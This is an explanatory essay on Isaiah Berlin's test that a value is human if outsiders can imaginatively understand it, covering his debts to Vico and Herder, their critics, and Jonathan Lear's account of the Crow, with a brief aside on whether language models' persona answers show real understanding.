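# Imaginative understanding of other ways of life as a test of genuine values

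## What does Berlin's test say, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), the British philosopher and historian of ideas who wrote *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), held that human beings pursue many ultimate values, that these values often conflict, and that no single scale ranks them. He added a test. A value counts as human if someone outside the way of life it belongs to could, with enough knowledge and effort, see it as an end a person might live by. Berlin gave the examples of a modern reader of Plato or of a medieval Japanese novel, who does not have to admire what the people in those books lived for, only to see how someone could live for it. He credited the idea to two eighteenth-century writers, Giambattista Vico in Naples and Johann Gottfried Herder in Germany.

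### Monism and pluralism

Berlin developed his position by arguing against an opposing view he called monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he defined it by three claims: every genuine question has only one true answer; there is a dependable method for finding that answer, even if nobody has discovered the method yet; and the true answers fit together into one whole, because truths cannot contradict each other. These claims cover questions about how to live as well as questions of fact. Berlin attributed this outlook to Enlightenment thinkers, who, he said, blamed conflicts between human goods on ignorance, misunderstanding or the deceptions of corrupt authorities. A monist who sees liberty clash with equality will conclude that somebody has misunderstood one of them. Berlin also thought monism dangerous, because a ruler who believes he has the one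 right answer has a reason to impose it by force.

Berlin replaced monism with value pluralism, the view that there are many objective ultimate values and that some of them clash even when everyone understands them correctly. Mercy clashes with justice, knowledge with happiness, and spontaneity with dependability. A judge who frees a guilty man out of pity gives up some justice, and defining mercy or justice better would not change that. Berlin thought the monist's harmonious world was incoherent as well as unattainable, because values that never conflicted would no longer be the ones we now call liberty and justice. In a 1968 letter he called the unavoidability of conflicting ends his one genuine discovery, although the American philosopher Sterling Lamprecht had published a very similar doctrine in 1920 and 1921.

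Berlin added that ultimate values are incommensurable. He seems to have meant that they have no "common currency" for comparing them in the abstract, and that no rule always puts one above another. Interpreters disagree about how far he took this. On a moderate reading, people can still weigh mercy against justice in a particular case and give reasons for their decision. On a radical reading, they cannot compare the two at all and can only "plump" for one, as Berlin sometimes put it. The moderate reading fits everything he wrote from the 1930s on, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though some of his more dramatic passages make the radical one hard to rule out.

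Pluralism makes it harder to explain why a bad value should be rejected. A monist can reject it because it is not the true answer, and a utilitarian can reject it because it produces too little happiness. Berlin could use neither argument, because he held that there are many values and that nothing ranks them. He needed another reason to exclude a taste for cruelty from a list that includes mercy and liberty.

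Berlin's account of where values come from makes the question harder. He often wrote that humans create values rather than discover them in the universe, yet he also insisted that values are objective, and he never quite explained how both could be true. "Objective" might mean that values are facts about the people who hold them, so that liberty is an objective value because some people want it and would be miserable without it. Or it might mean that facts about human nature make liberty good for human beings, whether or not they want it. If the word has only the first meaning, anything that anyone wants counts as an objective value. The encyclopedia's solution is to consider how widespread a value is and whether some defensible idea of human welfare supports it. Berlin relied more on whether other human beings can understand the value.

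### The difference from relativism

The political philosopher Leo Strauss in 1961 and the classicist Arnaldo Momigliano in 1976 both charged that Berlin's position amounted to relativism. Berlin answered Momigliano in print in 1980 and Strauss only in a private letter of 1992. In his later work he took great care to distinguish his position from relativism.

Berlin used "relativism" to mean the view that value judgements only express the taste or outlook of a person or group and are neither true nor false. He usually illustrated it with drinks. In "The Pursuit of the Ideal", the lecture he gave in 1988 on accepting the Agnelli Prize, one person prefers coffee, the other prefers champagne, and there is no more to say. Elsewhere one takes coffee white and the other black, and the speaker adds that neither can understand the other's preference. In a late autobiographical essay, quoted in part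 in Shunya's *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007), the relativist moves from taking milk in coffee to favouring kindness while somebody else prefers concentration camps. Berlin objected that a relativist has to treat the disagreement over concentration camps like the one over coffee. A pluralist thinks that people with different ends can go on talking, because each can come to understand what the other is pursuing.

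The newest revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* contains an objection to this that seems right. Differences of taste do not prevent understanding. Someone who takes milk in coffee can easily understand that another person doesn't, even if neither can give a reason. So Berlin's contrast needs one of two repairs. He could define relativism as the stronger claim that we can't imaginatively understand such differences at all, which is more than many self-described relativists would say. Or "understanding" a value could mean recognising that it has some claim on us, as well as knowing what other people value and why. The encyclopedia's example is Gauguin, the painter who put his art before his family. A person who would never do the same can still feel the pull of artistic vocation and rank it below family duty.

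The 1988 lecture points towards the demanding sense. Berlin leaves his listeners free to condemn another culture's values, but not to dismiss them, as they could a preference for champagne, as tastes that have no bearing on their own lives. The difficulty with the demanding sense is that whether a value exerts some pull depends partly on the person considering it. If a reader feels nothing at the thought of a hermit's life, the limit may lie in the hermit's values or only in the reader.

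Pluralism and relativism can also be distinguished without relying on the word "understanding". A relativist may hold that things have value only within a particular situation or outlook. Berlin disagreed. He admitted that only a minority of people in history had treated liberty as a pre-eminent ideal, but still held that it was a genuine value for everyone because of the way human beings are made. The sociologist Steven Lukes sums up the relativist alternative as "Liberalism for the liberals, cannibalism for the cannibals". If each side has only its own values, moral conflict disappears, but on Lukes's version of pluralism it remains because both values may bind both sides. Berlin never explicitly took Lukes's position, though his later writings lean towards it.

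### The test as Berlin stated it

"The Pursuit of the Ideal" is the most concentrated statement of Berlin's pluralism, and the test is central to it. He says that members of one culture can, by imaginative insight, understand the values, ideals and forms of life of another, even one remote in time or space. They may find those values unacceptable, but if they open their minds enough they can see how someone could be a full human being, a person they could talk to, and still live by very different values. Human ends are therefore many but "not infinitely many", because they must lie within what Berlin called the human horizon, the limit within which ends and values are intelligible to other human beings. He placed outside this horizon, for example, people who worship wood only because it is wood. He used "ends", "values" and "ideals" more or less interchangeably.

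In the late essay Berlin offered figures for the number of human values: "74, or perhaps 122, or 26". He plainly picked them at random, to insist that there is some number. The difference this makes, he said, is that if another man pursues a value that Berlin does not, Berlin can understand why he pursues it, or what it would be like, in that man's circumstances, to be drawn to it too. So a Quaker applying the test to the warrior's love of glory asks whether someone with the Quaker's human capacities, raised where the warrior was raised and facing what he faced, could have come to live for glory, not whether it appeals to a Quaker.

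A finite list of values could still include cruelty for its own sake, however, and an infinite list could omit it, just as the infinite list of even numbers omits seven. Values are excluded because they lie beyond the horizon, and Berlin gave no formula for where it lies. He thought of human nature by analogy with the human face. Faces vary enormously, yet people can tell a human face from a non-human one without being able to state the rule they use. He distrusted the idea of a fixed and fully specified human nature but believed that the variation has limits. He also seems to have believed in a "moral sense", which he connected with empathy, but he never developed the idea. The test is therefore closer to recognising a face than to checking a list of properties, and its verdict carries weight only if the people who apply it are good at this kind of recognition.

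Berlin allowed that some people could not apply the test. He thought understanding of moral views was possible among all people except those so cut off from normal human perceptions and feelings that others would consider them deranged or cognitively disabled.

Berlin's horizon is much wider than his core of values, which more or less all human beings share. He used the core to explain why people from different societies can agree that slavery, ritual murder and the Nazi gas chambers are wrong. The horizon includes values that only one society ever held, provided that others can make sense of them. Counting how many societies hold a value would have been a simpler test, but liberty would have done poorly on it because most societies have not put liberty first.

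### Understanding, approving and living by

Suppose a monk gives up property, family and conversation to be nearer to God. Berlin's test requires only that an outsider be able to understand this choice, not that they approve of it or be able to live that way.

Understanding people does not mean approving of what they do. An outsider may see exactly what the monk hopes for and still think that he has wronged the parents who needed him. The same holds in much worse cases, such as that of someone who kills a captive because he believes that the harvest depends on it. Anyone can follow his aim, which is to keep his people from starving, but his belief about how to achieve it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists mistaken factual beliefs and the wish to dominate others among the reasons why conduct can be intelligible and still unacceptable. Berlin had this distinction in mind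 long before 1988. In lectures on David Hume in the 1930s, he drew on the philosopher Max Scheler's criticism of Adam Smith's theory of sympathy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Isaiah Berlin* record, and he seems to have agreed with Scheler that someone who understands another person sympathetically still recognises that person's values as the other's.

Living by a value is harder than admiring it. An outsider may admire the monk without reservation but be unable to follow him, having no faith and no order to join. Berlin thought that the purposes people pursue are elements in "a total form of life", and that their society largely determines how they order those purposes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's comparison, values cannot be taken apart and put back together like Lego bricks. The test therefore allows for ways of life that nobody alive could take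 up, which is why Berlin could apply it to societies that vanished long ago. For the same reason, "an end a person might live by" has to mean an end that some person could live by in some setting, even if the person applying the test could not.

This emphasis on whole ways of life brings back the worry about relativism. In some lectures Berlin presented cultures as so unified that the way the Portuguese eat, dance and write their laws has more in common with the way they speak than with anything the Germans do, though it is often hard to tell whether he was speaking for himself or for Herder. If cultures were that unified, an outsider would have nowhere to begin. George Crowder, who has written several studies of Berlin's pluralism, argues that Berlin should have dropped the idea of incommensurable cultures, because if some values are universal, cultures overlap on them, and denying the overlap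 turns pluralism into cultural relativism. The encyclopedia's reply is that overlap does not produce a ranking. Two peoples may both prize courage and mercy but combine them so differently that no scale puts one people above the other. That reply seems sound, but for the test the overlap matters more than the ranking, because an outsider can start from shared values and work towards the ones that look strange.

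### Why language models come into it

A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or part of a word. By repeating this it can write at length, and further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. Persona prompting means instructing a language model to answer as a described person, such as someone born and living in Kenya. This matters for Berlin's test because the test relies on an outsider's imagination, and an outsider who wants to understand a distant society often has little but its texts to work from. A language model has processed far more of those texts than any historian could read, and on request it will explain in the first person why a monk or a warrior lived as he did. A model might help to apply the test if it has grasped from the inside what such people valued and why. But if it has only learned how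 such explanations usually go, a convincing answer is not evidence that anyone, or anything, has understood the value. Berlin's account of the humanities gives some reason to doubt that a model has this understanding. He held that we study nature from the outside and culture from the inside, and that we understand other people's pursuits because we share in the forms of experience those pursuits belong to, as beings who choose, feel and pursue ends ourselves.

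## What did Berlin take from Vico and Herder, and did he read them correctly?

Berlin credited the idea behind his test to Giambattista Vico and Johann Gottfried Herder, whom he discussed together in *Vico and Herder* (1976), a book built from essays he had first published in the 1960s. Vico (1668–1744), who taught rhetoric in Naples and had hardly any readers outside Italy in his own century, gave Berlin a theory of how we know the human past. Herder (1744–1803), a German clergyman and critic who influenced the Romantics and later nationalists, gave him the idea that each culture has its own standard of a good life. Scholars have objected to Berlin's use of both men. The objection about Vico matters most for the test, because Vico seems to deny that we can imagine the people he most wanted to understand.

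### Knowing what people have made

Vico's theory starts from a principle he announced in 1710, that "the true and the made are convertible". He meant that only the maker of a thing can fully know it. God made nature, so only God fully knows it. People can be certain about geometry because they construct its points, lines and figures themselves. In his major work, *The New Science*, Vico extended the principle to what he called the civil world, meaning religions, laws, languages and customs. He published the book in 1725, rewrote it for a second edition in 1730 and kept revising it until the 1744 edition, which scholars treat as definitive, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico (1668—1744)*. People made the civil world, so people can know it, and Vico was amazed that philosophers had studied nature instead. He explained the neglect by comparing the mind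 to the eye, which sees everything outside itself but needs a mirror to see itself. The mind, sunk in the body, notices bodies long before it notices its own workings.

One difficulty is that nobody alive today made ancient Greece. Vico's answer was that the principles of the civil world lie "within the modifications of our own human mind", so a modern person can retrace in thought how people with such minds must have proceeded. In *On Vico* (1985), a reply to the historian Perez Zagorin, Berlin admitted that this is obscure. Interpreters have taken Vico's "mind" to be a universal spirit, a collective unconscious or simply what all people have in common. Berlin preferred to read it as the minds of individual people, though he granted that some Christian Neoplatonism in Vico complicates this reading. He also drew a plainer distinction of his own, between knowing what something is and knowing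 what someone is at. A stone has no purposes, but a woman lighting a candle before an image does, and another human being can sometimes work out what they are.

Arnaldo Momigliano, who reviewed *Vico and Herder* in The New York Review of Books in 1976, was not convinced that we know history better than nature. He wrote that people control the physical world more easily than their own history, and that historians who take the unconscious, biology and economics seriously now tend to envy physicists, who can experiment. He did not find it obvious that he understood his own past more clearly than the past of the solar system. This is a good argument against Vico's claim to greater certainty. It is weaker against Berlin, who told Zagorin that he thought the two kinds of knowledge were different and neither was superior, because his test of genuine values requires only that they be different.

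Vico combined introspection with historical evidence. He treated myths as the civil histories of the earliest peoples, who in his view were all poets by nature. He studied the origins of words because he thought words keep traces of the things they first named. He also argued that a tradition preserved by a whole people for centuries must have some basis in truth, and that the broken remains of antiquity shed light once they are cleaned and put back in place. Berlin's favourite examples were the gods. Jove is both the father of the gods and the thundering sky, and Poseidon is both a bearded deity and all the seas of the world. A modern reader can make little of this, so Vico asked what the world must have looked like to people who could. Some of his answers are hard to take seriously, such as his claim that *lex*, the Latin for law, is connected with *ilex*, an oak whose acorns people gathered,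 and that the connection is a trace of humanity's passage from forests to huts, villages, cities and finally academies. Berlin thought this etymology was fanciful, but he considered Vico's question original.

Vico's main example was Homer. Vico concluded that the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* were not the work of one wise poet and that the Greeks of the heroic age had expressed their own customs and law in them. Those customs were savage. Achilles kills twelve Trojan prisoners at his friend's funeral and drags Hector's corpse behind his chariot. Vico thought that the cruelty and the poetry had one source, in people with violent passions, powerful imaginations and little capacity for abstract thought, so a gentler Greece could produce Plato but not another *Iliad*. He therefore did not have to explain such scenes away, as readers who expected a sage did. He made a similar remark about Egypt, where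 the grandeur of the pyramids might come from a barbarousness that "comports well with greatness", while refinement came from philosophy.

Berlin drew an argument for pluralism from this. If Homer's poetry needed a warrior society, no society can create such poems and also have the mercy and equality that a modern reader values. A perfect society containing every good thing is then impossible, however well people behave. People in a society without slavery can still enjoy the *Iliad*, but this doesn't weaken the argument, because Berlin claimed that ways of life exclude one another, not that people can't appreciate what a lost one produced.

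### Fantasia and the minds nobody can imagine

Berlin took *fantasia*, the imagination, to be the faculty that makes it possible to understand other ways of life. In *Comment on Professor Verene's Paper*, Berlin (1976) agreed with the Vico scholar Donald Phillip Verene that *fantasia* is a basic human faculty, at work both when people create a culture and when others understand it. Early peoples used it to make their gods, and we use it to "enter" (Vico's *entrare*) or "descend into" (*discendere*) their minds. In 1985 Berlin added that Vico could not have got anything like the truth out of what early peoples left behind without the historian's *fantasia*.

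Section 338 of *The New Science* is a problem for Berlin's reading of Vico. Vico writes there that he needed well over twenty years of research to descend from our gentle nature to a nature so savage that we are "completely forbidden from imagining it", though we may understand it with great effort. In section 378 he explains that abstract words, writing and arithmetic have drawn modern minds away from the senses, even among uneducated people. The first humans lived entirely in their senses and passions, so we cannot enter into their vast imagination. He returns to the point in section 700. His translators Jason Taylor and Robert Miner conclude that he rejects the view, sometimes attributed to him, that the historian's task is to imagine herself empathetically into the minds of earlier times.

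Berlin knew these passages. When he quoted "enter" and "descend into" in 1976, his references included, respectively, section 378, where Vico says that we cannot enter, and section 338, where he says that we cannot imagine. In 1985 Berlin wrote that we must try to enter the vast imagination of the first men "even though it is 'beyond our power' to do this". He may have meant an ideal that a historian approaches but never reaches. But Vico rules out imagining altogether, though he allows understanding.

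Verene's paper suggests a way to defend Berlin. It distinguishes the *fantasia* with which early peoples made their myths from the *fantasia* with which we place those myths in time and make sense of them. On this reading, Vico says we lack only the first kind. Berlin thought the distinction right and original, and it makes the book more consistent. But it also makes imagination part of what "understand" means in a sentence where Vico contrasts the two.

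Leon Pompa, whose study of Vico was influential, took the opposite view. He held that for Vico historical knowledge comes from rational reflection on our own minds, since people can be asked for reasons for what they claim to know but not for what they imagine. Auxier (1997), in *Imagination and Historical Knowledge in Vico*, objected that this turns Vico into Descartes, the philosopher he was attacking. Vico thought poetry was a kind of wisdom that existed long before philosophers, and he called the typical vice of his own reflective age a barbarism. Pompa concedes that all knowledge involves some imagination. Auxier is right that Vico valued imagination highly, but most of his evidence concerns what early peoples knew about their own world. It doesn't settle whether we come to know those peoples by imagining, and sections 338 and 378 favour Pompa on that question.

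These passages, however, are only about the first humans, whom Vico called *orribili bestioni*, horrible beasts, and who had barely begun to think in a human way. Homer's heroes came later and had marriages and laws and made long speeches. Berlin himself contrasted Vico's descent into the cave of the monster Polyphemus with a descent into "the brighter world of Ulysses". Vico probably thought even the heroes harder to imagine than most readers suppose, but, unlike with the first men, he doesn't rule out the attempt.

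So the doctrine that *fantasia* is the faculty of historical understanding belongs more to Berlin and Verene than to Vico. Vico himself held that we can understand more than we can imagine. A scholar may establish from myths and words that people took thunder for a god, and that fear of this god made them settle and marry, without being able to imagine what that terror was like. Vico's first men pass Berlin's test if the outsider has only to see that someone could live by a value, and why. They fail if the outsider has to feel some of the value's appeal, and Berlin would then have to place outside the human horizon the people whom Vico credited with founding human society.

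Vico, as either scholar reads him, doesn't explain how to tell a correct reconstruction from a wrong one. Berlin argued in 1976 that if we understand early peoples by analogy with ourselves, we risk anachronism, and Vico himself warned that scholars judge distant things by what is familiar and close at hand. If we understand them as we remember our own childhood, we depend on a comparison between societies and individuals that may be no more than a vivid simile. Berlin asked how we are to choose "between rival interpretations of history and coherent fictions", and said that as far as he could see Vico never clearly tells us. He thought that raising the problem might be Vico's greatest claim to immortality. Later theorists of interpretation took it up, but Berlin based his test on imaginative understanding, which he thought nobody had yet adequately explained.

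### Herder and feeling oneself into an age

Herder is a better source than Vico for the idea that an outsider understands by feeling. In *This Too a Philosophy of History for the Formation of Humanity* (1774), he attacked contemporaries who treated history as an ascent to eighteenth-century Europe. He argued that each nation has the centre of its happiness within itself, as a ball has its centre of gravity, and complained that Johann Joachim Winckelmann, the historian of ancient art, had judged Egyptian statues by a Greek standard. Herder thought that a reader who wants to understand a people must go into its age, its region and its whole history, and feel himself into everything. His verb for this is *hineinfühlen*, which Berlin glossed as empathy.

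Berlin liked to illustrate the advice with the shepherds of Judaea and the sailors of the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. To understand the Hebrew scriptures, a reader must enter the life of people who kept flocks in dry hills, and to understand the old Norse poems, the life of people who sailed stormy northern seas. Readers can do this without becoming shepherds. Someone who knows what a well meant to a family in a dry year will read a psalm about water differently from someone who treats the water as decoration.

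Herder could give this advice because other scholars had done the preparatory work, and Momigliano thought Berlin passed over them too quickly. Vico read no oriental language, and he avoided using the Bible as a historical source because he thought Spinoza had been wrong to treat it as a purely human document. Then Robert Lowth published his Oxford lectures on Hebrew poetry in 1753. Abraham-Hyacinthe Anquetil-Duperron enlisted as a soldier of the French India Company in 1754 to learn to read the sacred books of India and Persia, and he published the first translation of the *Zend-Avesta* in 1771.

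Herder's empathy could also mislead him. Momigliano notes that Herder was enchanted by the poems of Ossian, which he believed to be genuine ancient Gaelic verse. The Scottish writer James Macpherson had composed most of them in the 1760s from scraps of tradition. Herder felt his way into an age that had never existed in the form he admired, and he felt nothing that would have alerted him to the mistake. Berlin took the idea of empathy from Herder, and Herder's mistake is a real example of the problem Berlin raised about coherent fictions.

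Herder also wrote of a horizon, but his differs from Berlin's. He held that nature gave human beings a wide range of dispositions but put only a few within reach of any one people, and that after a little habit this circle becomes a horizon beyond which people hardly look. He even thought the resulting prejudice useful in its time, because it makes a people happy and holds it together. Berlin's horizon is the limit of what any human being could understand, whereas Herder's is the limit of what a particular people, given its habits, is ready to notice. Study can move Herder's horizon, or his advice to feel oneself into other ages would be pointless. A reader who finds a foreign value unintelligible should therefore suspect habit first. Berlin's metaphor makes this easy to forget, because a limit shared by everyone seems less like a fault in the observer.

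### Were Vico and Herder relativists?

Momigliano thought Vico and Herder had left Berlin with a problem he could not solve. If societies are at their best when their language, customs and religion are most fully their own, what standard is left for judging them? Neither Vico nor Herder would have admitted to relativism, Momigliano wrote, but if they did not intend it, "what right had the Greeks to be Greeks" rather than the reasonable men the Enlightenment had in mind? In Momigliano's reading of the book, Berlin looked patiently for a way to reconcile cultural pluralism with absolute values and had to admit defeat.

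Momigliano then applied the argument to knowledge. If each society has its own methods of understanding human affairs, as well as of evaluating them, he argued, no generally valid knowledge of history is possible. This is the more serious charge against Berlin's test, because if an outsider's understanding of the Homeric heroes is only a product of his own society's methods, it can't show that the heroes' values are human ones.

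Berlin answered in "Alleged Relativism in Eighteenth-Century European Thought" (1980) that the relativist reading of Vico and Herder was a mistake, and admitted that he had inadvertently contributed to it. Momigliano had quoted a passage of the 1976 book in which Berlin compares changing ideas of justice, property and liberty to a row of family portraits, and calls it senseless to subtract the differences in search of a central nucleus. A reader could easily conclude from this passage that nothing is common to all these ideas.

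Berlin's 1980 essay separates relativism about values, which he illustrated with coffee and champagne, from a more sweeping relativism. The sweeping kind holds that forces people do not control, such as class or unconscious drives, determine their whole outlook, so that nobody can step outside it. Berlin associated it with the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and did not find it in Vico or Herder. They asked their readers to see the ends of remote societies as ends for human beings like themselves, whose circumstances readers could come to understand with great effort. A writer who thought nobody could step outside their own outlook would have no reason to ask for that effort. Berlin took the same position more briefly in *Professor Scouten on Herder and Vico*, a reply to another critic, and added that the recognition of many, not necessarily compatible, values goes back at least to the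 sixteenth century.

Vico's text supports Berlin against Momigliano here, and more strongly than the family portraits suggest. Vico claims that all nations have some religion, contract solemn marriages and bury their dead. He dismisses reports of godless peoples in Brazil and southern Africa as travellers' tales meant to sell books. He treats agreement among peoples who never met as a sign of truth, and he ends his account of principles by warning anyone who wants to go beyond them to take care not to "pass beyond all humanity". This is close to Berlin's human horizon, although Vico fixes the boundary by what nations agree on and Berlin by what people can understand. Herder condemned the European slave trade in the same 1774 book in which he argued that every nation has its own kind of happiness.

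But the evidence that Vico and Herder were not relativists also counts against calling them pluralists in Berlin's sense. Vico thought that all nations go through the same sequence of ages, which "had to be, has to be, and will have to be", under the guidance of divine providence. Achilles' code belongs to one stage of this sequence, and is not an alternative that someone in eighteenth-century Naples might weigh against his own. Herder liked to compare civilisations to the ages of a single life, from childhood to old age, and Momigliano attributes to him the belief that God was telling different peoples different things. For both men, a divine plan guaranteed that the variety made sense. Berlin kept the variety without the plan, so he had to find the common element in people's ability to understand one another. That is a reasonable approach, but Vico and Herder did not take it, so their authority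 doesn't show that it works.

### The historians' case against Berlin's history

Other critics disputed Berlin's claims for Vico's originality. In "Vico and Berlin" (*London Review of Books*, 1981), the historian of linguistics Hans Aarsleff argued that Vico's supposed discoveries were commonplaces of the seventeenth century. The French mathematician Marin Mersenne, John Wilkins of the Royal Society and John Locke had all written that people can be certain in mathematics but not in physics. Locke had also remarked that the origins of words may let us guess what notions filled the minds of those who began languages. That remark makes it very hard to defend Berlin's claim that Vico was the first to grasp that linguistic forms are one of the keys to the minds of those who use them.

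Berlin (1981), in *Reply to Hans Aarsleff*, conceded that Vico had no influence outside Italy until Jules Michelet made him famous in the 1820s, and that there is no proof Herder had even heard of him when he first worked out his views in the early 1770s. Berlin conceded less about originality. He argued that one could find every one of Marx's ideas in some earlier writer and still miss the synthesis. In his view, nobody before Vico had used language, myth and ritual together to reconstruct, stage by stage, how the world looked to early peoples, or had asked what sort of society could have meant it when it said that everything was full of Jove. Berlin also credited Vico with extending the maker's principle from mathematics to human history. Thomas Hobbes had gone part of the way. Vico's translators quote Hobbes's argument that we can demonstrate civil philosophy, like geometry, "because we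 make the commonwealth". But Hobbes was reasoning from definitions to the duties of subjects, while Vico wanted to find out what had happened and what people had thought, which he could not learn from definitions.

Aarsleff reads Locke as holding that ideas are private, so that no speaker can ever fully know what another meant, and translation between nations raises the same problem that already exists between neighbours. Taken strictly, this would rule out entering into anyone's life, but a looser reading helps Berlin. People do understand their neighbours well enough for most purposes, and an outsider's understanding of a distant people might be incomplete in the same way and still have value.

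In 1985 Berlin answered Zagorin's criticism about the kind of science Vico thought he had invented. According to Berlin, Zagorin called Vico's writings chaotic, unclear and incoherent, and held that Vico meant his new science to search for causes, like the physics of the time. Berlin largely agreed about the chaos. On causes, he replied that one should look at how Vico uses the word, and that Vico spends most of the book describing how early peoples saw their world, which is nothing like what Galileo was doing. Berlin's reply seems right about most of the book, but it fits less well with Vico's claim that every nation must follow the same course. That claim reads much more like a law, and a scholar who enters into a people's outlook doesn't learn from it what they were bound to do next.

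Berlin's picture of the Enlightenment has held up less well than the rest of his account. He presented Vico and Herder as pluralists in revolt against a monist Enlightenment. An essay in The Point lists some of what this omits: Lessing's and Mendelssohn's pleas for religious toleration, Montesquieu's insistence that laws should suit local circumstances, and Voltaire's decision to begin the history of civilisation in China. It adds that Vico and Herder welcomed variety among nations but were hostile to it within them, and blamed Rome's collapse on its growing cosmopolitanism. It does concede to Berlin that Enlightenment toleration rested on a fixed view of human nature and so was not pluralism. Robert Norton, a scholar of German literature, similarly argued in "The Myth of the Counter-Enlightenment" (2007) that Berlin had taken over an older German picture of Herder as an enemy of the Enlightenment.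 Berlin was more careful than the label "Counter-Enlightenment" suggests, since in his reply to Aarsleff he described Herder as a critic of the French Enlightenment who freely admitted how much he owed it. Still, the contrast between monist philosophers and pluralist rebels is too simple, and the values of Berlin's own pluralism, including toleration, owe at least as much to the Enlightenment philosophers as to Vico and Herder.

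Berlin's history also tests his method. Czyżewski (2022), in *Isaiah Berlin as a Historian*, describes that method as the empathetic reconstruction of another person's mental world, and traces it to Vico's *fantasia* and to the philosopher R. G. Collingwood's idea that every way of thinking has "absolute presuppositions". In *Vico and Herder*, Berlin applied to two eighteenth-century writers the method he thought they had taught him to apply to Homer's Greeks. The resulting portraits are vivid and won Vico many readers in English, but they also resemble Berlin. Momigliano suspected that Berlin had found in the two men support for his own lifelong defence of minorities, including Jews, and the writer in The Point thought that he was really worrying about the twentieth century. Critics corrected the portraits with details that Berlin had smoothed over, such as Locke's remark on the origins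 of words or the verb in section 338. Berlin also appealed to the texts in his own defence. When Aarsleff denied that the philosopher Johann Georg Hamann had been Herder's teacher, Berlin told him to read Herder's letters.

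## What does entering into another way of life involve, and how well do people do it?

Berlin usually explained this kind of understanding by comparing it with things his readers knew from their own lives, such as what it is to be poor or to be converted. It differs from knowing facts, because someone can learn every statistic about poverty without knowing what it is to be poor. It also differs from knowing how to ride a bicycle, because it isn't a skill in doing anything. In "The Divorce between the Sciences and the Humanities" he added what it is to be an artist, a traitor, a child, a prisoner or a barbarian, and he connected all of these with an ability to get "into the skin of others". No reader has been all of those things, so imagination has to go beyond memory. Berlin admitted that understanding remote peoples takes "inspired guesswork" and that we can never be certain we have succeeded.

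At other times Berlin made entering another way of life sound much easier. In *Vico* (1969), a lecture at the Italian Institute in London, he said that people understand one another directly. A child cries when its mother is angry without first studying its own angry face in a mirror, and nobody works out what a speaker means by collecting evidence about the noises that Danes or Portuguese usually make. He thought the same was true of the dead, who still speak to us through buildings, manuscripts and paintings, and that distance merely makes them harder to understand. This comparison leaves out the fact that a child who misreads its mother's face usually finds out within seconds, while a historian who misreads a hymn from a dead religion may never find out.

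### The steps

Berlin never set out a procedure, but his examples and the practice of historians and anthropologists suggest roughly this one.

1. The outsider gathers evidence. In the 1969 lecture Berlin named three "gates" into past minds: language, mythology and institutions.
2. The outsider learns the people's concepts. In *Geisteswissenschaft and the Natural Sciences* Berlin describes the view that translation turns one form of human experience into another and always loses something, in prose as well as in poetry. An English word such as "honour" may be only a rough label for the word the people used.
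3. The outsider reconstructs their situation, meaning what they lived on, what they feared, what they believed about the world and which choices were open to them.
4. The outsider works out what they were aiming at.
5. The outsider sees that aim as an end someone could live for.

In practice people go back and forth between these. Someone can identify a people's aim without seeing why anyone would live for it. Berlin imagines people who worship wood only because it is wood. An observer could record their rites and establish beyond doubt that they want to worship wood, and still have no idea what they see in it.

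### The Crow and the coup-stick

Jonathan Lear, an American philosopher and psychoanalyst, examined the real case of the Crow in *Radical Hope* (2006). The Crow, a people of the western United States, lived by hunting buffalo until the government pressed them onto a reservation near the end of the nineteenth century. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor summarized Lear's argument, largely with approval, in a review, *A Different Kind of Courage* (2007).

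Lear relies mainly on the life story that Plenty Coups, a Crow chief, told the writer Frank Bird Linderman in the late 1920s. Toole notes in an essay on Lear's use of this evidence that Plenty Coups spoke through a translator, a few years before his death in 1932. Lear was therefore reading an old man's memories of his youth, written down in English by someone else. He also used the work of the anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow in the early twentieth century and found that war concerned everyone. Girls as well as boys were named after a famous man's exploits, women danced wearing scalps, and the Sun Dance was a prayer for revenge.

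An outsider has to learn the concept of the coup, a kind of exploit. In the form that matters most to Lear, a warrior facing the enemy drove a stake called a coup-stick into the ground, committing himself to hold that line or die defending it. The highest honour went to men who had many coups, which explains the chief's name. "Brave deed" would be a poor translation because it omits the enemy, who had to see the stick and understand that he must not pass it.

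Lear then reconstructs the situation in which people would prize such an act. The Crow followed the herds, so the limits of their territory kept moving, but they still had to claim the animals inside it and drive off rivals. Lear calls counting coups the minimal act that forces the other side to recognise a boundary. This explains why a nomadic hunting people might come to honour the coup, but a young man planting his stick needn't have been thinking about hunting territory. He presumably wanted honour among his own people. An outsider who confuses the explanation of a custom with the aims of those who follow it will tend to make those aims look more practical than they were.

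To see this honour as something to live for, modern readers have to connect it with everything else in Crow life, and Taylor thinks they find that hard because the parts of their own lives are so loosely connected. He imagines a violinist or a computer designer whose entire profession disappears. The loss would be a heavy blow, but they could still be spouses, churchgoers or members of a political movement, and they could start again. A former warrior on the reservation probably had a wife and children too, but Taylor asks what it meant to be a father if he could not hand on the skills of a warrior. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows where the two cases differ. Ferrell (2024), in *Metaphor as Method in the Writings of Isaiah Berlin*, argues that Berlin made experience intelligible through comparisons like this one, which need no common scale of measurement.

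Plenty Coups ended his story with the disappearance of the buffalo, when the hearts of his people "fell to the ground". He added, "After this nothing happened." Lear takes those words almost literally, and explains them by distinguishing two ways in which something can be impossible. After the last buffalo has died, a customer can't have a buffalo hamburger but can still try to order one. If there were no restaurants any more, and the word "ordering" had lost its meaning, nobody could even try. Similarly, a warrior who failed to hold his line had still tried to count coups. On the reservation, with wars between tribes over, nothing a man did could amount to trying, and going through the motions with a stick would have been a sad piece of nostalgia. On Lear's reading, Plenty Coups meant that the Crow had lost the acts through which a Crow life could go well or badly, and that words such as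 "courage", "chief" and "warrior" no longer had a clear use. A Crow woman of the time said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

Plenty Coups did find a way to go on. As a boy he had gone into the wilderness to seek a dream, as was Crow custom. In the dream he was told that the old life would end and that he should listen like the chickadee, a small bird that the Crow thought wise. He took this to mean that the Crow should watch other peoples and learn from them. He led them into farming, urged the young to go to university and travelled to Washington to defend Crow land. Lear calls his attitude "radical hope" because he hoped for a good that the Crow did not yet have the concepts to describe.

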